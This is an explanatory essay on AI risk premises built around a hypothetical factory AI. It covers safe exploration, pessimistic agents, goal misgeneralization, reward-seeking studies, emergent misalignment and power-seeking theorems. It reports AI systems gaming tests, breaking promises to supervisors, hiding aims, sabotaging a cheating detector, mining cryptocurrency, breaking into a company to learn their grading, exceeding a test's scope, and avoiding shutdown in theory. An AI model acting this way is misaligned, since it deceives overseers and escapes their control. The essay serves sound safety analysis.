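A system that always uses the best option it knows is *exploiting*. It may miss a better option forever because of one unlucky early result. But if it keeps trying alternatives, it wastes effort on bad ones. The standard simple version of this trade-off is the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with different, unknown average payouts.

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proposed a rule for it called UCB1. The rule tries every option once. After that, it calculates a total for each option and picks the highest:

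average score + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

Here *t* is the total number of trials so far, and *n* is the number of trials of this option. The second term is a bonus for unfamiliarity. It shrinks as *n* grows, because with more trials the true average is less likely to be much higher than the observed one. It also rises slowly with *t*, so the rule eventually selects an option again even if it hasn't been tried for a long time.

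Suppose a familiar bolt supplier has averaged 0.80 over 400 orders, on a scale from 0 to 1, and an unfamiliar one has averaged 0.60 over two. At *t* = 402, the familiar supplier gets a bonus of about 0.17, for a total of 0.97. The unfamiliar supplier gets a bonus of 2.45, for a total of 3.05, so the rule picks it. This total can exceed the maximum score of 1 because it is a deliberately generous guess at how good the supplier might be, and two orders provide very little evidence about that.

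If the unfamiliar supplier kept averaging 0.60, the rule would choose it for 86 orders in a row before going back to the familiar one, losing about 17 points at 0.20 per order. But Auer and colleagues proved that the rule's expected loss from not always choosing the best option, called *regret*, grows only with the logarithm of the number of trials. By their theorem, the expected loss for these two suppliers over 10,000 orders is at most about 369 points, while always choosing the worse supplier would lose 2,000.

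The loss never stops growing, however. Lai and Robbins had already shown that, under mild assumptions, logarithmic growth is the best any rule can achieve over the long run. A rule that performs this well has to keep returning to options that look bad, though less and less often.

This does little harm with bolts, because a bad box costs perhaps $200 and takes perhaps an hour to sort, and it doesn't make next week's bolts any worse. The proof relies on these same conditions, that every score lies between 0 and 1 and that an option's average does not depend on earlier trials.

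Suppose the options are instead pressures for the rig that tests finished pumps. A higher pressure would finish each test sooner but has a 1% chance per test of bursting the rig. If its record looked like the unfamiliar supplier's, the rule would keep choosing it until the rig burst or 86 tests had passed, and the chance of a burst would be about 58%. Scoring a burst as 0 badly understates the loss, because a burst rig can kill someone and end all later tests. The rule also tries every option once, and that alone could cause the disaster.

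### Agents that must try everything

Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids this difficulty by assuming that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that under a suitable policy the agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from every mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, worked out what happens to a very thorough learner without that assumption.

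Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1. The *value* of its policy is a weighted average of the rewards it can expect from now on, with later rewards usually counting for less. The agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, the gap between its policy's value and the best value available from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1. This standard is easier to meet than it sounds because the comparison starts from the agent's current position. An agent that has fallen into a pit only has to do as well as is possible from there.

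The theorem also assumes that no course of action in the real environment leads to nearly perfect rewards forever, an assumption Cohen and colleagues call No Heaven. Under these conditions, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or *incapacitated*, meaning that it no longer gets recognizable opportunities that carry even a small fixed chance of destroying it. In the real world that would be a serious loss of ability, just as a driver who has no way to crash has no control of the car.

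The proof shows that the agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose the factory AI has shut off a furnace's cooling water for a minute on a thousand occasions, and output fell each time. There is a possible world that matches all of this experience but in which the next attempt brings perfect rewards forever. The agent's guarantee covers that world too, so it must eventually try again. The same argument applies after every later attempt. If each attempt has at least a chance *ε* of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving *n* attempts is at most (1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *ε* at one in 1,000, the chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is about one in 22,000.

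Practical systems have no guarantee of asymptotic optimality and don't need one, because the guarantee covers absurd worlds as well as likely ones. An agent can decide that it has explored enough. Cohen and colleagues give the example of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable model of the world, weights each by its probability and maximizes expected reward. AIXI is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring for good.

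They illustrate this with a choice between a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and a gamble that gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, with an even chance that it never gives any reward. On the first step, the gamble is worth trying, because trying it once has a value of about 0.59, compared with 0.50 for the safe action. After the gamble has failed at step 100, the probability that it will never give a reward has risen to 102 in 103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent chooses the safe action.

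The theorem also describes the limit of infinite time, so it gives no date by which the event must happen, and an owner might replace the factory AI after three years. The agent's destruction wouldn't make a global catastrophe more likely either, since a factory AI that wrecked its own servers would no longer be running. But the theorem applies to any event, so the event could equally be an explosion that kills the night shift and leaves the AI running in a distant data center.

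The result does mean that no developer can guarantee the owner both that a system will reach the best possible performance in whatever world it is in and that it will never cause an accident it remains able to cause. The owner has to give up some of the first guarantee to get the second.

### How language models explore

A factory AI built from a language model would probably not use anything like UCB1. During reinforcement learning, trainers usually have a language model attempt the same task many times, and the attempts differ because the model picks each word partly at random. Training then makes the behavior in the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

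Training can make rare behavior common. If an odd approach turns up once in 100,000 attempts and the training run includes two million, it will appear about 20 times. If it scores well, training makes it more frequent, which creates more chances to reinforce it. The approach might be a clever way to sequence the lathes or a way to make the shipping records look better than the actual shipments. Because these attempts happen during training, developers can contain the results if they have sealed the environment properly. But the ROME agent began mining cryptocurrency on its developers' processors during training, which suggests that developers sometimes fail to do this.

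A model can still explore, in the everyday sense, after its training has ended. If a supplier's website rejects an order, an AI agent may try the supplier's other website, a phone call or a different supplier. A persistent system with a difficult target will try unfamiliar actions when familiar ones have failed, even if nobody programmed a bonus for doing so. Exploration is therefore most likely when the factory is already in trouble.

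### Safer ways to explore

Cohen and colleagues sort earlier methods of safe exploration into a few families. Some change the score, for instance by penalizing risk or rewards that vary a lot. Others have the agent copy an expert, practice in simulation, or ask for help when the current state is unlike any it knows. Another allows only actions after which the agent can probably return to its earlier state. Under this limit, the factory AI could try a new trucking company for a week, but it could not cancel the contract that keeps its only nearby foundry in business.

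Each family depends on something that is hard to get right. The last needs a model that correctly identifies which actions are reversible. Asking for help in unfamiliar states needs a measure of similarity that picks up the relevant differences even when they are small, such as the cones that distinguish a closed freeway lane from an open one.

Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, never explores by itself. Instead, it sometimes lets a mentor, who could be a person, make the decision, and watches what happens. It is more likely to do this the more it expects the result to change its probabilities. Because there is only a finite amount to learn, it hands over decisions at a rate that falls toward zero, and it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor.

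Mentee was tested in a ten-by-ten grid containing dispensers that gave a reward of 1 with 75% probability and traps that gave −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 simulations, Mentee collected more reward than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It handed about 7% of its moves to the mentor. The experiment demonstrates the idea, but it is little evidence about factories because the grid is tiny and the mentor knew every danger.

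Letting a mentor choose the exploratory actions has an advantage over having someone approve the AI's proposals, which a factory owner would more naturally do. Cohen and colleagues point out that a mentor may never carry out some dangerous sequence of actions, because it is too complicated and strange to occur to anyone, yet may fail to recognize the danger when somebody else proposes it. For example, the plant manager would never think of a 40-step furnace procedure that ends in an explosion, but might well approve it if the factory AI submitted it on a busy afternoon.

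Mentee is cautious only in how it explores. When it acts on its own, it maximizes expected reward, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong generalization could still lead it into disaster. The winning schedule that looked 3.7% better than it was had the same problem.

### Pessimistic agents

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent extends the caution to those decisions. It holds many models of the world, each with a probability that it updates as evidence comes in. At each step, it selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability reaches a fixed threshold, *β*. It then judges every plan by the worst result that any of those models predicts, and follows the plan whose worst result is best.

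Say the factory AI is considering a new way to harden pump shafts, and three models give these forecasts:

| Model | Probability | New process | Old process |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| B | 37% | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| C | 3% | 0 | 0.75 |

An agent that maximizes expected reward chooses the new process, which averages about 0.84. A 95% pessimistic agent also chooses it. Models A and B together hold 97% of the probability, so this agent ignores model C, and the worst remaining forecast for the new process is 0.80. A 98% pessimistic agent has to include model C, which lowers the worst forecast to 0, so it keeps the old process.

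The agent also decides at each step whether to defer to its mentor. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and uses them to forecast how well the mentor would do. If the forecast exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor decides. The mentor also decides if every plan has a worst-case value of zero. In the example, the 98% pessimist has a worst-case value of 0.75. If it forecasts 0.90 for the plant manager and draws a margin of 0.10, it lets the manager choose how to harden the shafts.

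Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it, so the result is relevant to unforeseen states. For any such event, there is a model that matches reality until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event happens, any evidence against this model is equally evidence against the true one. A pessimistic enough agent therefore continues to take the model into account, and avoids the event or leaves the decision to the mentor.

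A corollary is that, with high probability, an event that has never happened before is not useful to the agent as a means to reward. This bears on the premises about compute and machines outside the AI's scope. If no one at the pump factory had ever moved purchasing money into the cloud account, a sufficiently pessimistic factory AI would not expect to gain anything by doing so.

The guarantee requires extreme pessimism. If the gloomy model starts with probability *w*, the chance that the agent ever causes the event by itself is at most (1 − *β*)/*w*. If *w* is one in a million, getting that bound below 1% requires a *β* above 99.999999%. At a *β* of 95%, the bound is greater than 1 and guarantees nothing. A long apprenticeship in which the mentor makes every decision would help, because it raises the probability of models that predict well. The theorem covers only events that are simple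 enough for the agent's models to detect, and it doesn't cover disasters that the plant manager causes.

An agent that considers every model down to a probability of one in 100 million will reject almost anything new. Cohen and Hutter prove only that its performance at least matches the mentor's in the limit, and they give no bound on how long that takes. They think it could do better than the mentor, and in a toy example it does. The mentor picks heads or tails by flipping a coin, heads earns twice the reward, and the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. They argue informally that people overlook many patterns that even a 99% pessimist could safely use. But the agent as defined needs far too much computation except with very simple models, so nobody could install it at the pump factory. Approximations might keep some of its caution, but the proof wouldn't apply to them.

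Owners would be hard to persuade to use even a workable version. If pessimism makes the factory AI turn down one new process that would have cut costs by 1%, the owner loses $76,000 a month, nearly a tenth of the profit. An AI that only matches the plant manager gives the owner little reason to hand over the factory, so the firms most willing to grant the authority in premise 1 are likely to want a lower *β*. The owner can see the cost of each rejected improvement in the accounts but will never learn which rejection prevented an explosion. After a few years without an accident, the case for lowering *β* will look strong.

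## How the system's goal can depart from its owner's intention

Suppose the owner of the pump factory trains the factory AI on a single score, the reported cost per pump dispatched on time, where lower is better. In a normal month the factory spends $7.6 million and dispatches 40,000 pumps, so the score is $190. Almost everything a good manager would do lowers the score, from wasting fewer castings to fixing a hot bearing before it stops a lathe.

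Premise 3 is that the AI's objective will depart from the owner's intention in some novel states. With this score, that could happen because the score leaves out something the owner wants, because the AI learned the wrong goal from a good score, or because the AI pursues the score itself. In an ordinary month, an AI with any of these problems would appear to be doing good work.

### A score of $190 a pump

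*Specification gaming* means getting a good score in a way the designers did not intend, because they specified the score badly. The pump score counts a pump as soon as it leaves the loading dock, whether or not it leaks. This rarely matters, because only about 1% of pumps fail the pressure test, and the factory can repair those and still ship them on time. But one month the foundry delivers a bad batch of castings, and 30% of the pumps have hairline cracks that nobody can repair. If the AI holds back the cracked pumps, the factory dispatches 28,000 pumps and the score rises to $271. If it ships everything, the score stays at $190 and customers receive 12,000 pumps that leak.

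Goal misgeneralization is still possible even if the owner then repairs the score, so that only sound pumps count and an outside auditor checks the costs. Throughout training the factory had plenty of orders, and each pump cost less to make in busier months because $1.6 million of wages, power and other costs was spread over more pumps. An AI that learned to keep the lathes busy would have scored as well as one that learned to keep costs down.

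The difference shows when a recession halves the orders. The owner would want to make only 20,000 pumps, at $230 each. The AI keeps every machine running and fills the yard with pumps nobody ordered, which raises the cost to $380 for each pump dispatched. This time the mistake does worsen the score, but if training has ended, a bad score no longer changes the AI's goal. By the time the plant manager sees the figure, the factory has spent an extra $3 million on parts.

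*Reward-seeking* is harder to fix with a better score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the degree to which a model forms beliefs about its grader, the process that scores its work, and adjusts its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards. Some reward-seekers would want a good score for its own sake, while others would want it to protect another goal, since a model with good scores is less likely to be retrained.

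A reward-seeking factory AI makes good pumps as long as that is the easiest way to get a good score. But if the factory changed its accounting software, and for a few weeks the AI could edit the cost figures before the auditor saw them, it could report a cost of $150 a pump without changing how it makes them. An AI whose only goal was to keep the machines busy would have no reason to alter those figures.

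One incident is usually not enough to tell whether a system has a narrow bad habit or is a reward-seeker. A model may cheat on a coding test from a habit that training happened to reinforce, without reasoning about how its work is scored. A reward-seeker may never cheat if it expects the grader to notice. The distinction matters to the owner because a narrow habit may affect only one kind of task in the factory, while a reward-seeker could misbehave wherever it sees a way to score well without doing the job as intended.

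### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralization is now mostly of historical interest. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agents often ran past it to the right-hand end, still jumping over obstacles. Their skill had carried over to the new levels, but they had learned to run right instead of to get the coin.

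Varying the training levels by moving the coin in a few percent of them reduced the error considerably. A better reward would not have helped, because the reward was correct throughout. At the pump factory, the equivalent of moving the coin would be to include some recessions in the training, which is easy if the developers think of it. The experiment showed that this kind of failure can happen, but its error rates are a poor guide to modern language models, which learn from far more varied material and can be told in plain words to get the coin.

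### When cheating on tests spreads

Misbehavior in one narrow task can also affect what a model does elsewhere. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (reward hacking is another name for specification gaming, and RL is reinforcement learning). They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training process that they knew allowed such cheating. The model learned to make the tests pass without solving the problems.

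At about the point where the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to, in tests that had nothing to do with getting code to pass. When the researchers asked it about its goals, roughly half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear well-behaved while hiding other aims. When they asked it to work on a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time.

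Standard safety training, in which people or other models reward good answers in conversation, made the model behave well in conversation. But the model kept misbehaving in agentic tasks, where it takes many actions in a row with software tools. This is worrying for the pump factory because the AI's work there is almost entirely such tasks, but an owner who wanted to check its character would probably start by talking to it.

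One surprising remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model kept cheating, but most of its wider misbehavior disappeared. One interpretation is that cheating leads a model to act like a rule-breaker in general only when the cheating breaks its instructions. Højmark and colleagues describe the remedy as partial and cite later work in which it still led to unwanted behavior.

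The researchers made the cheating more likely by supplying the documents and choosing vulnerable tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training. But it makes small faults in a score look more serious. If training had rewarded the factory AI for fudging dispatch times, the owner could not assume the damage was limited to dispatch times.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

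A reward-seeking AI and an honest one behave identically as long as the grader rewards honesty, so an observer can't tell them apart by watching them work. Højmark and colleagues, of OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, got around this by changing what models believed about the grader.

They generated thousands of fake documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, and trained two copies of the same model on them. One copy learned that the grader prefers some feature *f* while OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

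gap = *R*(grader prefers *f*, leadership prefers the opposite) − *R*(grader prefers the opposite, leadership prefers *f*)

Here *R* is the share of a copy's work that has the feature. A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. For most comparisons, the researchers first converted the shares to log-odds, so that features already very common or very rare could still show a change.

The documents have to describe two authorities with conflicting preferences. In early trials they described only one, and the models often inferred that everyone else shared its preferences. For example, a model that starts using double quotation marks because its grader likes them might assume that its users like them too.

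The researchers began with harmless matters of style, including quotation marks. They tested four checkpoints (versions saved at successive stages) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favor, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. The growth was strong on short programming problems but smaller and less certain on some longer exercises. The gap changed much less when the documents set users against leadership, or either of them against a fictional European law.

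They then turned to honesty. In one evaluation, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, which it then needed in order to finish its coding task. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and a leadership that demands honesty, or the reverse. These are the shares of runs in which the model broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
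|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke the promise at nearly the same high rate before it was given any of the documents, so they did not teach it to lie. The rate fell only when the checkpoint came to believe that the grader rewards honesty. In one transcript, the model recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, worked out that automatic tests would probably decide its score, then made the promise and broke it. The researchers picked that transcript because it was striking, but each rate in the table comes from about 300 runs. A second evaluation, in which the model had to decide whether to falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

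A factory AI like the late checkpoint would report cracked castings as long as it believed honest reports earned a good score. It might stop if a change in the owner's paperwork led it to believe that only the cost figure counted toward the score, even if the owner had always wanted honest reports.

There are reasons for caution. The checkpoints had no safety training, so they are not the o3 that OpenAI released, and nearly all of the tasks involved code. The researchers also tested the method on three models they had trained to please a known authority. It usually identified the right authority, but on three of four evaluations the model trained to please the user appeared to favor the grader slightly. The method did better with models that Redwood Research, another safety organization, had trained to cheat. On one style feature, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's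 gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

One attempt to repeat the main result has failed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) reports applying the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and not finding the effect. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always make models seek reward.

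Some evidence of reward-seeking also comes from outside these experiments. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan are skeptical of many warnings about AI and take a middle position on what such incidents mean.

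### Why variety may favor reward-seeking

More varied training fixed the CoinRun agents, but recent theory suggests that training the factory AI in as many different situations as possible could make reward-seeking more likely.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework splits the change in a trait's frequency into training pressures that researchers can measure. It predicts that, with the same total compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

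Suppose a developer trains a system on 10,000 practice runs. If all of them take place in a pump factory, a habit such as keeping the lathes busy can be rewarded and strengthened in all 10,000. If the developer instead spreads the runs evenly over 100 kinds of work, that habit can be rewarded in only the 100 factory runs, because it doesn't help with other work, such as legal work. Working out what the grader wants can help in all 10,000 runs in either case.

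An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, gave a similar result. Reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate by the end if training was diverse enough. The rarer it was at the start, the more diverse the training had to be, and the boundary between cases where it dominated and cases where it didn't was nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales.

This argument is incomplete, because doing what the owner intends is also a general strategy. It works in both a pump factory and a law office, and it earns as much reward as reward-seeking wherever the grader judges correctly. Reward-seeking earns more only where the grader makes mistakes. If 2% of the 10,000 runs have a grader that a model can fool, reward-seeking has an advantage in 200 of them. Variety therefore seems most dangerous when developers add new environments faster than they can check the graders, and less dangerous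 when each new grader is as reliable as the old ones.

A model might also come to want things other than reward in this way. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several related motivations are at least about as plausible and carry different risks. For example, a factory AI might care less about this month's score than about remaining the version that the owner keeps in service. It would then have a reason to behave well even in a month when nobody was scoring it, as long as the owner might later check the records.

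### Knowing an intention and acting on it

A common objection to the paperclip story is that language models understand what people mean. An owner who tells one to cut late deliveries to zero doesn't need to add that it must not bankrupt the factory. This has changed since Bostrom wrote, when it was hard to see how anyone could express a human intention in a form a machine could use. Models' understanding also helps with training, because developers can have one model judge whether another did what the instructions plainly meant.

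The AI's understanding of what its owner intends is good but incomplete. When the evaluation group METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 some of its hardest software tasks, the model occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On an open-ended research task, it also chose poorly which measures of success to focus on. The pump factory's owner made a similar mistake with the cost figure, but here the AI would make it.

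But premise 3 can hold even if the system understands its owner's intention. The late o3 checkpoint could state what leadership wanted and did something else, much as a salesperson on commission may know that the company wants satisfied customers and still push a contract that will disappoint them. A system that knows the intention can act on it, but whether it does depends on what training has reinforced.

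Released models also sometimes depart from their owner's intention. In 9 of 43 runs of a security test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond what the test allowed and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic blamed its own security practices for this and related incidents, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also faults the models for motivated reasoning and a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task."

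Other evidence is more encouraging. OpenAI reports that its models have scored substantially better since o3 on traits such as admitting uncertainty and staying open to correction. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), an Anthropic researcher posting as evhub thought most current language models were "pretty well aligned," but remained very worried about future ones.

Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeker would also do well on tests of good behavior, because it tries to please the grader. The warning is fair, but if every good result might be an act, no result could count against premise 3. Experiments that change what a model believes the grader wants avoid this problem, because an AI that really follows its owner's intention should keep doing so after the change. If several new models in a row passed such tests, that would be good evidence against the premise.

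### Departures on rare occasions

A system might also follow its owner's intention nearly all the time and depart from it only on rare inputs. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (RohanS, 2026), the researcher Rohan Subramani is about 90% confident that current AIs try to reasonably balance what developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. He still believes that their behavior on the remaining inputs could leave a greater than 10% chance of an existential catastrophe. Owen Cotton-Barratt disagreed in the same discussion. He thought that most of the risk comes from AIs that consistently have large unintended goals, and that occasional bad goals make that outcome more likely.

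It is hard to judge the risk by counting how often the AI departs from its owner's intention. If the AI running the pump factory makes 400 decisions a day, it makes 146,000 a year. Departing from the owner's intention in one decision out of 10,000 would mean about 15 departures a year, most of which might be no worse than a poorly chosen trucking company. But departures would be more common in unusual conditions, such as a flood or a month of cracked castings, when mistakes tend to do more damage and the plant manager is busy. The catastrophic scenario also requires at least one departure to last long enough for the AI to gather resources for its own purposes, which a single bad decision about freight would not do.

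### Whether anyone would build such a system

In a 2020 interview on the *80,000 Hours* podcast, the researcher Ben Garfinkel questioned how a system with a badly wrong goal would come to exist. Developers shape an AI's abilities and goals through the same process of training and testing, whereas in the classic stories engineers first build a superintelligence and then type in a goal. A system with an absurd goal would do absurd things while it was still weak, and its developers would notice and change it. They are therefore unlikely to build a system that has an absurd goal and is also able to do vast harm.

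This objection works well for the AI whose goal is to keep the machines busy. The first time orders dipped by 5%, it would buy too many castings, the plant manager would complain, and the developer would add slow months to the training. Nobody would give it a bigger factory until it stopped overbuying. By the time it could run the whole supply chain, the developer would have made many such corrections.

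However, the corrections only remove faults that people can see. As a reward-seeking AI becomes more capable, it makes better pumps and passes each test because doing so earns a better score. Its developers therefore have no obvious moment to object. In the o3 run, the model's goals and abilities did develop together, as Garfinkel expected, but its tendency to side with the grader grew too.

That run had no safety training, so it doesn't show that OpenAI would have failed to correct the tendency before release. Garfinkel's point also suggests that the final goal is unlikely to be very strange. After years of correction, a factory AI might care more about reporting low costs than about having them, but it is hard to see why it would want to cover the planet in pumps. Premise 3 requires only a goal that matches the owner's in every situation anyone has checked but differs in some other situation.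 The scale of the harm then depends on what the AI can do to pursue that goal, which the later premises cover.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is the most detailed public argument about whether current models have such goals, though it is a company's case for its own products. It argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is unlikely. Its claims include that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, and that severe misalignment present in all contexts but undetected by Anthropic is very unlikely. For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, the kind Premise 3 is about, the report claims only that the expected harm is low. Anthropic lists as a limitation that such cases may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

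In February, Anthropic rated the chance that its models would tamper with an organization's systems or decisions as "very low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company raised the rating to "low" in August because of recent security incidents.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models was indeed low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment," and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic had left out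 of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, although it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. None of these limits gives the reviewers an obvious reason to be harsher than the evidence warranted.

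Limited capabilities also stop being a reason for reassurance as models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which followed in November and drew on extensive non-public data, again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. The factory AI is highly capable by definition, so its owner could not rely on limited capabilities and would need evidence about the AI's objective.

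## Why more computing power serves many goals

Premise 4 is that more compute will serve the factory AI's objective, whatever it is. If this is right, an observer could predict part of the AI's behavior without knowing its goal. An AI that aims to make sound pumps and one that aims to keep reported costs low would treat a batch of cracked castings differently, but both would have a use for rented processors.

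### Different goals, the same means

*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that almost any advanced AI system would develop certain "drives" unless its designers counteracted them. These include protecting itself, keeping its goals unchanged, acquiring resources and using them efficiently. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), a later page on Omohundro's website, describes a robot that only wants to play good chess. It needs processors to run its algorithms and money for chess books and tutors, so its harmless goal gives it a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It also has a reason to get resources early, because it can then use them for longer and keep rivals from taking them.

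*The superintelligent will* (Bostrom, 2012) divides the argument into two theses. The *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so nobody can infer the factory AI's objective from its skill. The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals.

In 2014, the computer scientist Stuart Russell claimed that a capable enough system will seek more computing power and other resources because these help it "to succeed in its assigned task." Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues quote him in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* and give the example of people who ask an AI for a cure for Parkinson's disease. These people might approve of a plan to rent computing power and search through possible remedies, but object to one that builds so many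 robotic laboratories that it damages the biosphere.

### What the factory AI would do with more compute

The pump factory's cloud budget covers 20,000 processor-hours a month, and the obvious use for more is to find better schedules. Suppose the possible schedules differ in cost with a standard deviation of 1%, and the simulator predicts each one's cost perfectly. The best of 5,000 random schedules will cost about 3.7% less than the average one, and the best of 50,000 about 4.2% less. Ten times the compute therefore saves another half a percentage point. A cleverer search would do better than random sampling, but its gains from extra compute would probably shrink too.

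The AI could also simulate each schedule under more kinds of trouble. If a late truck ruins a schedule one week in 50, a simulation of ten weeks has an 82% chance of missing the problem, while a simulation of 200 weeks has less than a 2% chance. Extra copies of the AI could negotiate with several foundries at once. Spare processors would sit idle most of the week, but if a bearing overheated, they would let the AI work out a new schedule in a minute instead of an hour.

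All of this would help an AI that wants exactly what the owner intends, the AI that wants to keep the lathes busy, and the one that wants a good score. Premise 4 seems right, as a claim about what is useful, for nearly any objective a factory AI might have.

### One final state or three

Omohundro and Bostrom argued for this idea from examples, and Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) developed a mathematical theory of it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

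Suppose a system must choose between two actions. Action A leads to a single final state, where the system stays permanently. Action B lets the system choose any of three other final states. Only the final state matters to the system, but an observer doesn't know which one it prefers, so the observer treats the value of each as an independent draw from the same continuous distribution. Ties have probability zero, and each of the four states is equally likely to be the best. The system can reach three of them through B, so B is the best action with probability 3/4. If it could reach 99 states through B, the probability would be 99%.

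At the pump factory, action A might be to cancel the rented processors and run the current schedule all year, and action B to keep the processors and choose among three new schedules.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by how well the system could do from a given state, averaged over possible reward functions:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

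Here *V*\* is the total reward the best policy would collect from state *s*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for already being in *s*, because the system can't change that. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. E is the average over reward functions. If values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the final state behind A has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The junction behind B has a power of 3/4, the average of the largest of three draws.

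The theorems do not assume that the goal is random. There are 24 ways to assign any four different values to the four final states, and in 18 of them the highest value lies behind B. The general results extend this counting. Roughly, if one set of options contains a copy of another with the states relabeled, then at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favor the larger set as favor the smaller one.

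Turner and colleagues apply this to shutdown, which they treat as a single state that the system can't leave. If a system maximizes average reward over the long run, avoiding that state is best under most rearrangements of the rewards. In Pac-Man, for example, being caught by a ghost leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other outcomes possible.

They only conjecture that far-sighted optimal systems tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They also show that gaining more power is not always the best choice. In one of their examples, one action gives the system a power of 3/4 and the other gives it 2/3, but the first is the best choice with a probability of only 1/3.

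### Goals that nobody drew at random

The theorems assume a finite number of states, a system that can see which state it is in, and a policy that is optimal for its goal. A real factory AI works from a stock count that may be wrong, and it makes mistakes. Turner and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites later theorems that extend the results to some policies that are not optimal and to agents that learn their goals, so the assumption of optimal behavior looks like a smaller problem than the assumption that the system can see its state.

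A bigger problem is that developers don't choose goals at random. The philosopher David Thorstad makes this objection in detail in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values describes a person who prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of ways to rearrange the values so that he prefers a crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

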